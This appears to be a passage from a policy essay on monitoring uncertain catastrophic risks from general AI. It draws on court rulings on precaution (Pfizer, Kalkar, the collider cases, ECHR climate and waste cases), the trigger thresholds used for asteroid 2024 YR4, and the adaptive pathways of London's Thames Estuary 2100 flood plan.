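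All of this concerns what members of the public believe shortly after reading something. The complaint is stronger when it is about money, expert staff and parliamentary time, which are more clearly limited than people's capacity to worry. Loi and colleagues point out that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Nobody has shown that this money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination or surveillance. For a small monitoring office the conflict is less severe, because much of the work overlaps. Officials concerned with either kind of harm can use tests of what new systems can do and reports of what went wrong with them. The complaint would be much stronger against an office that took its staff from an overstretched data protection authority.

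### Dangers that nobody has listed

Requiring that someone be able to name a sign to look for answers Pascal's mugger, but this test excludes all unknown unknowns. Kolt describes two features of AI that make this a practical problem. Researchers see only the abilities they test for, so a system may have others that nobody has noticed. Abilities can also appear abruptly. In one case, training a model for longer was enough to take it from complete failure on certain logic and mathematics questions to almost perfect scores. An indicator gives little warning if it stays flat until the ability appears.

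A government can still check its own assumptions when it has no theory of what would happen if they failed. Planners at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method of listing the assumptions a plan depends on and choosing a sign that would show each one failing. The EU group's statement in 2018 that all AI was confined to particular domains was an assumption of this kind, and an official could have asked every year whether it was still true.

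Anomalies are a second thing to watch. Kolt notes that a database exists for incidents with AI systems in use, but that none existed for incidents during research and development, where odd behaviour might appear first. He proposes that governments test the most advanced systems themselves or through contractors, require developers to disclose the results of their own audits, and protect and reward employees who report large-scale risks. He also suggests paying outsiders who find flaws, and planting flaws to see whether anyone reports them. Planting flaws deserves more attention than it has had, because it measures the detection rate that was only assumed in the cost comparison, although it can do so only for flaws that someone thought to plant.

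The last reply is that governments can prepare in ways that help whatever happens. Kolt wants them to use different kinds of rules and regulators and to act at different stages of development, so that one failure does not cause the others to fail. He also wants them to keep testing which measures work. The swine flu programme, for example, left the United States with a nationwide disease surveillance system even though the epidemic never came. Kolt also wants governments to give more weight to worst cases when they compare costs and benefits, though he concedes that even a varied set of measures may fail.

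Kolt can name most of the dangers he calls black swans, such as crop failures caused by farming software or chemical weapons designed with the help of AI. His proposals for testing and disclosure suit these dangers better than unforeseen ones. Only the anomaly reports and general preparation help much with those. An unexplained anomaly can justify an investigation but not a restriction, because nobody can say which activity to restrict until investigators identify the danger.

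## What courts have required before a remote danger counts

Courts deal with uncertain dangers in two kinds of case. In the first, a government has restricted someone because of the danger, and it has to justify the restriction when that person challenges it. In the second, a government has done little or nothing, and someone who feels threatened sues to make it act. She has to show that the government owes her protection, which is usually much harder than justifying a restriction, so governments may act against many dangers without being obliged to. For general AI, this means that a parliament might be free to limit research even though no citizen could have forced it to.

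### When a state may restrict people

The leading EU case is about virginiamycin, an antibiotic added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. In December 1998 the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member states, banned this use. The ministers feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and pass the resistance to bacteria in people, so that doctors could no longer rely on a closely related medicine. Denmark had warned of the danger, but the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had studied the Danish evidence and found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. Pfizer, the manufacturer, therefore had respectable scientific support when it asked the court to annul the ban.

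In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), the EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, rejected all of Pfizer's claims on 11 September 2002, according to a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). In passages quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, a German Law Journal article, the judges did not require "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk", but held that a preventive measure cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. The scientific data available when the authorities act must adequately support the existence of the risk, even if they do not prove it.

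To show this, the authorities need a risk assessment, which has a scientific part and a political part. Independent experts use the best research they can find to estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be, though the judges did not require a numerical probability. The political authorities then decide how much risk is too much, but they may not insist on zero risk. They may also depart from the experts' conclusion if they give reasons of comparable scientific weight, as the Council had done.

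Virginiamycin was a fairly easy case for the ministers, because the product was on the market, resistant bacteria existed, and scientists could test whether resistance passed between kinds of bacteria. The uncertainty was about how often this happened outside the laboratory and how much it would matter in hospitals.

The judges' approach resembles the policy in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). According to IFT Daily News (2000), the policy covers cases in which the evidence is insufficient, inconclusive or uncertain, but a preliminary scientific evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern". Authorities may then stop a product's distribution or order its withdrawal (EUR-Lex, *The precautionary principle*). The Commission worried that governments would use precaution as an excuse to keep out foreign goods. It therefore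 wanted measures to be proportionate, consistent with those in similar cases, based on a comparison of costs and benefits, and reviewed as new data came in.

The European Commission also counted funding a research programme as a possible precautionary response. Someone who only wants to monitor a danger can therefore appeal to the same policy without justifying a ban. Monitoring also makes a later ban easier to defend, because a government that has ignored a danger for years will have no scientific assessment to show a court.

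### The Kalkar reactor and the risks that citizens must bear

In December 1972 the authorities in North Rhine-Westphalia, in western Germany, issued the first construction permit for a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar. A breeder turns a common form of uranium into plutonium, which is poisonous, highly radioactive and usable in bombs. A farmer who lived about a kilometre from the site sued. His side argued that a country running on plutonium would have to guard it so closely that the police would watch plant workers, their families and their acquaintances. The regional appeal court shared some of these fears for citizens' freedom, and thought parliament should have decided on breeders in a more specific law than the Atomic Energy Act. It referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

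In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act. It agreed that only parliament could decide whether to permit nuclear energy, because the decision affected citizens so deeply, but held that parliament had already done so. The Act required every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The licensing authority could grant a licence even if it could not rule out future damage with absolute certainty, but the more serious the possible harm, the lower its probability had to be.

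The German Federal Constitutional Court held that demanding a law that excludes every danger with certainty would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any official approval of technology. All citizens therefore have to bear the residual risk, which is the uncertainty beyond the limit of "practical reason". Residual risk is different from small risk. If engineers can describe how an accident would happen, they must deal with it even if it is very unlikely. Citizens have to accept only the possibility of an accident that nobody has good reason to expect.

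The judges held that the constitution may oblige parliament to re-examine a law if unforeseen developments call its basis into question. They saw no need for this in 1978, because Kalkar was only a prototype and parliament would not decide on the industrial use of breeders until the 1990s at the earliest. But where there could be reasonable doubt whether the feared dangers would materialise, every branch of the state had to make every effort "to recognize possible dangers in time" and to counter them. German constitutional law thus contains something close to a duty to monitor, which arises before any duty to restrict.

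The duty to re-examine a law is hard to enforce, though. The judges left it to the political authorities to decide whether the dangers had become probable, so parliament largely judges for itself whether it has to act. The duty also depends on knowing what parliament assumed when it passed the law. If nobody recorded those assumptions, it is hard to show that one of them has failed.

The wording of the Act offered another way to keep the law current. It tied the required precautions to existing scientific knowledge, so they became stricter whenever scientists learned of a new danger, without parliament having to amend anything. The judges called this a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". A law that refers to generally recognised technical rules tends to fall behind the technology, because practitioners first have to agree on the rules. Referring to scientific knowledge shortens that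 delay, but companies and citizens cannot tell in advance exactly what the law will require, and officials end up making many of the important decisions.

No court had to decide whether breeders had undermined the basis of the Act. Builders finished the Kalkar plant in 1985, but the state's governing party had turned against nuclear power and the operators never obtained a licence to run it. *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte* recounts that the project ended in March 1991. The farmer's side had expected 120 breeders to be running in Germany by 2025, but there were none. This does not prove that the fears were unfounded, because Germany never came to rely on plutonium for its power.

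### The claim that a collider could destroy the Earth

In 2010 the same court dealt with a case about the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which protons collide at almost the speed of light. CERN, the European physics laboratory, was starting it up. Under one theory of gravity, the collisions might produce tiny black holes. A German woman living in Zurich feared that these would grow and swallow the planet, in the worst case within five years. She wanted Germany, a member of CERN, to press for a limit on the collider's energy until somebody had refuted the warning empirically.

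Most physicists saw no danger. They did not know whether the collider would produce any black holes, but they expected any that appeared to evaporate at once. Even if the theory of evaporation was wrong, cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions in the atmosphere for as long as the Earth had existed, without destroying it. Very dense stars, such as neutron stars, also could not exist if tiny black holes could destroy them.

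Three judges declined to accept the woman's complaint for decision, though the principles they began with might seem to favour her. According to the German Federal Constitutional Court (2010), the greater the possible harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must protect people. If a scientific project could cause harm on an apocalyptic scale, experts must be able to rule out that harm for practical purposes. Where scientists discuss a comprehensible way a catastrophe could happen, or at least cannot completely rule it out, the state must take suitable precautions and must not help cause the danger.

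But the woman first had to give reasons to think that the harm could happen at all. The size of the harm can lower the probability she must establish, but it does not remove this requirement. Otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by describing a sufficiently terrible result, much as Pascal's mugger succeeds by promising a larger reward. The judges wrote that without such a requirement, officials could not tell relevant warnings from "irrelevant hypothetical prophecies".

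They also explained what an adequate warning requires. Its author must engage with the evidence against it, argue at the technical level of the field, and avoid assumptions that contradict the field's established knowledge. Others must be able to check the proposed causal chain independently. The woman relied partly on "atto-quasars" and superfluidity, but by her own account nobody had published these ideas or worked them out even in outline. The few scientists who took the danger seriously claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. According to a news report, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the woman could not explain coherently how the disaster she feared would happen.

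The judges distinguished the collider case from Kalkar, where everyone agreed that the plant would contain deadly radioactive material but disagreed about whether engineers could control it. The government and most physicists denied that the collider posed any danger to control.

A good objection to this reasoning is that when experts calculate a minute probability of disaster, the chance that they have made a mistake may be much larger than the probability itself, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in "Probing the Improbable" (2010). The judges recognised part of the problem when they wrote that scientific knowledge is always provisional, but they thought that a society that does research has to live with this. The objection is weaker for the collider because the physicists had several arguments, and a mistake in one would not undermine the others.

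Judges elsewhere reached similar results. A US court dismissed a suit over the Large Hadron Collider by a retired nuclear safety officer and a Spanish journalist for lack of a "credible threat of harm", according to Zyga's *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (2010). The court added that the US government did not control the collider and was the wrong party to sue. A later claim in North Rhine-Westphalia failed because CERN's 2003 and 2008 safety reports ruled out the danger, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

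### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 2 of the Convention protects the right to life. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the court explained when this requires the police to protect someone from a criminal. A London teacher had become obsessed with a pupil, and in 1988 he wounded the boy and shot his father dead. The family argued that the police had ignored warning signs.

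The court held that a state breaches Article 2 if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual or individuals" and did not take reasonable steps to avoid it. The judges did not want to impose an impossible burden on the police. They found no breach because the family could not point to a moment when the police should have known that lives were in danger.

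A danger that might threaten everybody in thirty years is neither immediate nor directed at an identified person. For hazardous activities, the court has relaxed the requirement that the person be identified. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), it found a breach after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip killed 39 people in the surrounding slum. The authorities could not know who would die, but an expert report had warned them two years earlier that the tip could explode.

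*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v Switzerland* (2024) concerned a danger that extends over decades. An association of older Swiss women, who are especially vulnerable to heatwaves, complained that their government was doing too little about climate change. By 16 votes to 1, the court found a breach of Article 8, which protects private and family life. It relied on findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. It held that there were sufficiently reliable indications that climate change existed, that it threatened people's rights now and in the future, and that states knew about it and were able to act.

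The judges explained how the "real and imminent" risk test might work for climate change, without deciding whether Switzerland had breached the right to life. The threat to life would have to be serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, with some closeness in time between the threat and the harm. This test is easier to meet than the one in *Osman*, but a claimant still needs solid evidence that the threat exists. The court also limited who could sue. Four women who had applied as individuals could not show that climate change affected them severely enough, so only the association could continue.

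The European Court of Human Rights went further on scientific uncertainty in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). For decades, criminal groups and others had dumped, buried and burned toxic waste in an area of Campania, around Naples and Caserta, where about 2.9 million people live. Nobody could establish exactly how the pollution would affect a particular resident's health. According to the registry's summary of the judgment, this uncertainty did not remove Italy's duty to protect the residents, because there was a "sufficiently serious, genuine, ascertainable and imminent risk". The judges unanimously found a breach of the right to life, as Verfassungsblog's *A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life* (2025) reports. Blackstone Chambers, a set of London barristers, calls the court's approach precautionary, and Heri (2025) describes it as a risk-based approach to causality.

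The residents did not have to prove that the waste would make them ill, but the waste was known to exist. A prosecutor had told a parliamentary inquiry that investigators found about 980 illegal waste dumps between 2000 and 2002, and medical researchers had reported unusually high cancer mortality in parts of the area. The case therefore supports protection when a hazard is known but the extent of its harm is uncertain, though it gives little help to someone who cannot yet show that the hazard exists.

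The court gave Italy two years from 30 April 2025, when the judgment became final, to produce a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform. According to the 1996 parliamentary inquiry, the authorities had known of the dumping since at least 1988. The residents therefore waited 37 years for a court to order monitoring, which might have helped them most at the beginning.

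### How the tests might apply to general AI

None of these decisions concerned AI, and it is unclear whether any court has ruled on a claim that a government must protect people from general AI. The analysis below applies the tests to AI by analogy, and judges could disagree with it.

If the EU had banned research on general AI in 2019, the ban would probably have failed the test in *Pfizer*. The EU's expert group had called the long-term concerns speculative, and nobody had carried out the scientific assessment the court requires. The regular assessments the group recommended would not have had this problem.

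By 2026 the EU could point to powerful systems in use, published tests of their abilities and recorded incidents. A restriction on models with a particular dangerous ability would be much easier to defend than a ban on "superintelligence", because scientists can test for the ability and officials can explain how it would lead to harm. Disagreement among experts would not be enough to invalidate the restriction, as the Pfizer case showed. But an authority that restricted research to prevent humans from losing control of AI would need evidence of that danger, and a test showing that a model can break into computers does not provide it.

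A German citizen who demanded protection from general AI in 2019 would have had a better case than the woman who feared the collider. Specialists had published detailed arguments about how an advanced AI might escape human control, and many of their critics thought these arguments weak or premature but did not claim to have refuted them. AI researchers also had no evidence of safety comparable to that from cosmic rays, which had produced collisions like the collider's countless times without destroying the Earth.

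The citizen would probably still have lost if she had asked for restrictions. The feared chain of events began with a machine that nobody knew how to build, so nobody could check the later steps. She would have had a better chance if she had asked the state to monitor the danger, because the duty to recognise dangers in time arises where reasonable doubts are possible. Muller recommended roughly this a year later. Even then, the judges could have let the government decide how to monitor it.

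A citizen bringing a similar claim in 2026 could describe the danger more convincingly, but she would also have to show that the state had done nothing or that its measures were plainly inadequate. EU law now imposes duties on the developers of the most powerful models. A court that refuses to settle scientific disputes for the government is unlikely to find those duties plainly inadequate unless something has gone badly wrong.

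At the European Court of Human Rights, a claim about general AI in 2019 would have failed even the relaxed test from the climate case, because the threat to life was not sufficiently ascertainable. Today, someone who can show that an existing AI system endangers her has a much better chance. But more evidence might not help someone who fears human extinction, because she has to show that the danger affects her personally, and extinction would affect everyone equally. An association cannot easily sue in her place either, since the court held in *Cannavacciuolo* that the special rules for associations apply only to climate change. The court could extend those rules, but so far it has declined to do so even for toxic waste.

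The duty to re-examine laws, from the Kalkar case, may be more useful to people who think AI has made existing law outdated. They would need to prove only that an unforeseen development has undermined what parliament assumed, not that a catastrophe is coming. In 2018 the EU's experts wrote that all existing AI was confined to particular domains. If the German parliament had passed a law on that assumption, and engineers then built systems that worked across many domains, parliament might have to re-examine the law, though it could still decide to leave it unchanged.

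## The probability trigger used for asteroid 2024 YR4

Muller's proposal for general AI named no monitor, indicator or trigger, but astronomers who watch for dangerous asteroids have all three. In January 2025 they used their main trigger for the first time, because asteroid 2024 YR4 had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Four weeks later, that chance had fallen almost to zero.

### How astronomers watch for asteroids

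Survey telescopes photograph large parts of the sky and pick out points of light that move. The Minor Planet Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, collects the positions and lists new candidates online, so that other observers can follow them up with more precise telescopes. Three groups then independently calculate whether each object could hit the Earth: NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS) in California, a centre of the European Space Agency (ESA) in Italy, and NEODyS, also in Italy.

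Astronomers cannot predict exactly where an asteroid will be in eight years because every measurement of its position has some error. The simplest way to estimate the probability of an impact is to compute thousands of orbits that fit the observations and find the share that hit the Earth. This probability reflects what astronomers know about the orbit, since the asteroid is either on course to hit the Earth or not.

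The Torino scale rates asteroids from 0 to 10 based on their size and their probability of hitting Earth. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review that NASA assigned to a US Air Force colonel, reports that two or three asteroids a year reach level 1 and most soon return to 0. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction.

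Two bodies endorsed by the United Nations decide what to do about such an object. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, links observatories, space institutes and independent astronomers. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which ESA chairs, brings together space agencies that might have to study or deflect an asteroid. They reported their triggers to the UN in the *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017), almost eight years before anyone needed them.

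| Action | Who acts | Size | Probability | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of the possible impact | IAWN | over 10 m | over 1% | no limit |
| Begin planning on the ground | no body named | over 20 m | over 10% | within 20 years |
| Begin planning possible space missions | SMPAG | over 50 m | over 1% | within 50 years |

SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* describes the 1% threshold as a compromise between "not being overly alarmist" and warning too late, and as a figure governments can understand. The 20-metre limit is low because the asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 injured more than 1,500 people even though it was only about 18 metres across.

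Planning a space mission requires a lower probability than planning for an impact on the ground, because a mission can take many years to prepare and carry out, and planning one doesn't commit anyone to launching it. The triggers lead only to warnings and plans. Governments decide whether to take expensive steps such as an evacuation or a launch.

### From discovery to the all-clear

On 27 December 2024, ATLAS, a NASA-funded survey, found 2024 YR4 with a telescope in Chile. The asteroid had passed the Earth two days earlier, at about twice the distance of the Moon. Observers in Arizona, Australia and Japan confirmed it within 12 hours. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) reports that all three centres immediately found a possible impact on 22 December 2032.

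| Date | Estimated probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% | Astronomers discover the asteroid |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% (CNEOS) | A large telescope in Chile supplies precise new positions |
| 27 January | just over 1% | The three centres agree that the asteroid has crossed the threshold |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN issues its first warning |
| 5 February | 1.6% | SMPAG decides that it is too early to recommend missions |
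| 18 February | 3.1% (CNEOS) | The estimate peaks |
| 23 February | 0.004% | IAWN prepares the all-clear, which it sends the next day |

In the week before the probability crossed 1%, the centres' estimates ranged from 0.5% to 0.99%. SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that IAWN began to prepare its warning only once all three centres agreed that the probability was above 1%. Waiting for agreement delayed the warning briefly, but it protected governments from a warning based on one centre's mistake.

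IAWN estimated in its warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), that the asteroid was 40 to 90 metres across and could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres from where it struck. It said the probability of impact might rise to "a couple tens of percent" by April but would more likely fall below 1%. The UN's space office passed the warning to all member states the next day.

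SMPAG had a harder decision because its trigger required an asteroid larger than 50 metres, and the estimated size range extended above and below that limit. According to GPS Daily's *ESA Monitoring Potential Threat from Near Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, ESA had announced before the group met in Vienna that it would evaluate spacecraft options if the impact probability stayed above 1%. The probability stayed above 1%, but SMPAG decided it was too early to recommend missions. It would reconsider by early May, after the asteroid had faded from view, or sooner if the threat grew. Borzych explains that the thresholds were recommendations and that waiting for better data would lose little time.

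In March the James Webb Space Telescope measured the asteroid at 60 metres, give or take 7. EPSC-DPS's *2024 YR4* (2025), a set of abstracts from a planetary science conference, puts the chance that it was larger than 50 metres at 92%. So the asteroid probably already met SMPAG's conditions in February, when the group postponed the planning its own document recommended. The delay did no harm, and the group set a date for its next decision. But a body that is free to postpone an agreed response could also do so for a bad reason.

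IAWN left itself less discretion about later warnings. According to its meeting summary (IAWN, 2025), it decided on 4 February to notify governments again if the probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded in April. It therefore set the conditions for an all-clear before knowing whether they would be met.

At the peak on 18 February, CNEOS estimated the probability of impact at 3.1%, ESA at 2.8% and NEODyS at 2.3%. New position measurements from a telescope in Arizona lowered the estimate that evening, and within three days it was below 1%. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) closed the alert on 24 February, when the probability was about 1 in 26,000.

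### Why the probability rose before it fell

Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line 1,275,000 kilometres long, and that every point on the line is equally likely. The Earth lies on the line and is about 12,750 kilometres wide, so it covers 1% of the line. The impact probability is 1%, ignoring the Earth's gravity.

New observations then shorten the line to 425,000 kilometres, a third of its previous length. If the Earth is no longer on the line, the probability is zero. If the Earth is still on it, the Earth now covers 3% of the line, so the probability has tripled even though the asteroid has not changed course. Further observations may raise the probability again, but if the asteroid is going to miss, the line eventually becomes too short to include the Earth and the probability falls to zero.

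For 100 asteroids in this position, the Earth would still be on the shortened line in about 33 cases. One of those 33 asteroids would hit, and the other 32 would miss after their impact probability had tripled. This is why the odds commonly rise before they drop to zero, a pattern described by Bruce Betts of the Planetary Society, quoted in Discover's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032* (2026).

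A 3% estimate already allows for the likelihood that it will fall to zero and the small chance that it will climb towards 100%, so the likely fall is no reason for an official to ignore it. In the example, the 1% at the start is likewise the average of what may follow, a one-in-three chance of 3% and a two-in-three chance of zero.

### The chance of an impact on the Moon

As the range of the asteroid's possible positions narrowed, it stopped including the Earth but still included the Moon. By June 2025, the estimated chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon had reached 4.3% (Strickland, 2026, *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*). Such an impact would not have seriously endangered people on Earth, but researchers thought it might threaten astronauts on the Moon and satellites orbiting the Earth.

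The asteroid was by then too faint for telescopes on the ground, so the probability of a lunar impact stayed at 4.3% for months. Astronomers had expected to wait until 2028 for better data, but two of them, Andy Rivkin and Julien de Wit, realised that the Webb telescope might detect the asteroid earlier. It did so on 18 and 26 February 2026. The asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon, and IAWN's *2024 YR4* records that the probability of a lunar impact fell to zero on 5 March. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that the new positions rule out an impact on Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

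The estimated probability of an impact on the Moon had been higher than any estimate for the Earth, but the written triggers covered only impacts on the Earth, not the danger that a lunar impact could pose to satellites. Scientists who worked on the case have since suggested adding lunar impacts to routine monitoring, according to EPSC-DPS.

### Whether the warning was a mistake

IAWN told governments that the asteroid had an almost 99% chance of missing Earth, so the fact that it will miss is not evidence against that estimate. If the probabilities are accurate, about 99 of every 100 warnings issued at a 1% chance of impact will be followed by a miss. Raising the threshold to 50% would avoid most of these warnings, but governments would lose time they might need when an asteroid is going to hit.

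A low threshold is sensible only if the response uses few resources and is reversible, and this response met both conditions. Officials sent notices and held meetings, and astronomers diverted telescope time from other observations, including about ten hours for the first Webb observations. Nobody evacuated a city or launched a spacecraft. Few other warnings competed for attention, since IAWN heard at its February meeting that an asteroid of this size reaches a 1% impact probability only about once in 50 years. If one in 100 of these hits, an impact would occur roughly every 5,000 years.

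The system had weaknesses that are easy to overlook because the outcome was good. Radar gives very precise positions, but only while an asteroid is close. The one suitable working radar could have observed 2024 YR4 until about 29 December, but the asteroid's rating had not clearly risen above zero by then. A NASA infrared telescope in Hawaii could have observed it until 2 January, but the telescope's astronomers had not yet heard about the rating. Both opportunities had passed weeks before the probability reached 1%.

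The 1% trigger alerted governments early enough but came too late for some of the best measurements. An earlier trigger that only alerted more observers would help them make such measurements in time, and it could be set at a very low probability because it would alarm hardly anyone. Borzych reports that NASA and IAWN tested an automatic alert of this kind when another asteroid reached Torino level 1 in April 2025. He also expects two new observatories to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current ones do. Warnings may then become more frequent, and governments may pay less attention to them.

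If the probability of impact had still been 3% in April 2025, space agencies would have had to decide whether to spend large sums on a mission that would probably prove unnecessary, and nobody knows whether they would have agreed. Astronomers expected no new data until June 2028, four and a half years before the possible impact.

### How far the method suits general AI

Astronomers understand gravity well enough to calculate impact probabilities, and they have correctly predicted several impacts by asteroids a few metres across, hours in advance. Nobody has a comparable theory of how general AI would arise or what it would do. The machine-learning researchers' median answer of 5% for outcomes such as human extinction was well above IAWN's 1% threshold. But no agreed observation would move that answer to 50% or to 0.004%, whereas a few clear nights of observation were enough to change the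 estimate for 2024 YR4 this much. A warning based on the 5% figure would therefore not help anyone decide what to measure next.

Astronomers can also estimate base rates by counting asteroids and working out how often one of a given size should hit the Earth. General AI has no earlier cases to count. The time limits in the asteroid triggers can't be applied to general AI either, because experts disagree by decades about when it might arrive, whereas astronomers knew the exact day on which 2024 YR4 might strike.

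Asteroid and AI monitoring also differ in who supplies the data. Astronomers share their observations through a public clearing house, and an independent observer in Japan helped to confirm 2024 YR4 with a telescope 26 centimetres wide. Much of the evidence about advanced AI comes from tests that developers run on their own unreleased systems, which outsiders cannot repeat without permission. A developer that expects a result to lead to restrictions has a reason to interpret it favourably or delay the test.

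Governments could still write down their triggers years in advance, plan only small steps for weak evidence and decide what would end an alert, as the asteroid bodies did. They could not copy the 1% probability threshold, and someone other than the developer would need the right to check for whatever AI ability or event replaced it.

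## The lead-time triggers in London's Thames flood plan

London's flood planners know that the rising sea will eventually be too high for the city's defences, but they don't know when, because they don't know how fast it will rise. The astronomers who tracked 2024 YR4 had the opposite problem, since they knew the date of the possible impact but not whether it would happen. If the planners build too late, the Thames may flood London, but building too early means spending billions of pounds decades before they need to, perhaps on the wrong structure.

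In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk from England's main rivers and the sea, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan with its partners. The planners worked out what they might build, what they would measure and how long each choice could wait, rather than choosing one set of defences for the whole century.

### Two limits on the Thames Barrier

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich in east London. The gates usually stay open, and walls upstream hold back ordinary high tides. When forecasters expect a tide to top those walls, for instance because of a storm in the North Sea, the Environment Agency closes the gates. Areas downstream rely only on their own, higher walls, according to the agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. Together these defences protect about 1.42 million people.

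The Barrier is limited by its height and by wear. It is high enough to protect central London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. Tides that high become more likely as the sea rises, and the agency expects the Barrier to fall below the required standard in about 2070. Higher seas also mean more closures, which leave engineers less time for maintenance, so the agency allows an average of 50 closures a year. Raising the upstream walls reduces the number of closures because the gates can stay open during higher tides.

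The planners therefore count the Barrier as failing when it no longer meets a standard, even if London has not flooded. This lets them plan for its failure without waiting for a flood.

### Pathways and tipping points

The Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and three colleagues set out a general method for this kind of planning in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), using the Rhine delta as their example. They call the point at which a policy stops meeting its objectives an "adaptation tipping point". For a flood wall, this might be a half-metre rise in sea level. The tipping point is a condition, so its date depends on how fast the sea rises.

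Haasnoot and her colleagues call indicators "signposts". In their approach, a trigger has to come early enough for the next policy to be ready before the tipping point. They draw the choices like a metro map, where each line is a policy that runs until its tipping point and the stations show where planners can change to another line. The Thames plan came out a year before their paper, so it is an early example of the approach rather than an application of the finished method.

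London has seven options for the Barrier. The agency could upgrade it, or upgrade it later and store flood water on four marshes in the meantime. It could build a new barrier downstream, at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach, with either one set of gates or two sets and locks for ships. It could also add a second set of gates and locks to the existing Barrier. The four options without locks have very similar balances of costs and benefits. The agency can't yet justify the cost of locks and a second set of gates, but expects to need them by 2120 whichever option it chooses.

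The original planners assumed that the sea would rise 90 centimetres by 2100, but made the plan adaptable to a rise of up to 2.7 metres, according to a summary of the first review. They set the height the walls must reach at each stage but left the dates open, so the same work would be done sooner if the sea rose faster.

If someone builds houses on the land a new barrier would need, that option is lost, so the agency wants the right to use land for every option until it has chosen one. It is considering 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 square kilometres at Gravesend Reach, and intends to secure the land it needs by 2050.

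### What the reviews found

The Environment Agency reviews its indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The ten indicators include sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, the operation of the Barrier, the number of people and homes at risk, and public attitudes to flooding.

In the first review, completed in 2016, the Environment Agency found that the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the rate assumed in the plan. The reviewers found no discernible trend in the highest storm tides, peak river flows or Barrier closures, and left the dates unchanged.

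The second review, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), used a longer record. The sea at Southend had risen by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990 onwards. The share of defences in their target condition had fallen from 98.6% to 97.5%, just below the 98% goal, perhaps because the defences were wearing out faster than expected. There was still no statistically significant rise in closures. But national climate projections had changed, and the agency adopted the highest of the new sea-level scenarios, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, because a flood in London could do extreme damage.

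The agency published the updated plan in April 2023. The main dates changed as follows.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Finish raising the downstream walls, first stage | 2040 | 2040 |
| Finish raising the upstream walls, first stage | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have that option working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Finish raising the upstream walls, second stage | 2100 | 2090 |

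Planners brought the date for the upstream walls forward by 15 years because they expected the Barrier to reach its closure limit sooner. *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* (Brand and Haigh) describes the model behind this change. It simulates many combinations of sea level, storm surges, river flow and forecasting accuracy. It also includes natural tidal cycles that last several years. The gates have to close more often at the peak of a cycle, so the Barrier may reach its limit earlier than average conditions would suggest.

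The Environment Agency made two changes to its schedule that monitoring the sea alone would not have revealed. It moved the choice about the Barrier ten years earlier to allow enough time for planning and approval before construction, although it still expected the Barrier to last until 2070, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15. The deadline for those walls stayed at 2040, so planning has to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of 2035, even before allowing for construction time.

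### The latest start date

To find out how long they can wait, planners work backwards:

latest start date = expected date of failure − time to decide − time to build − safety margin

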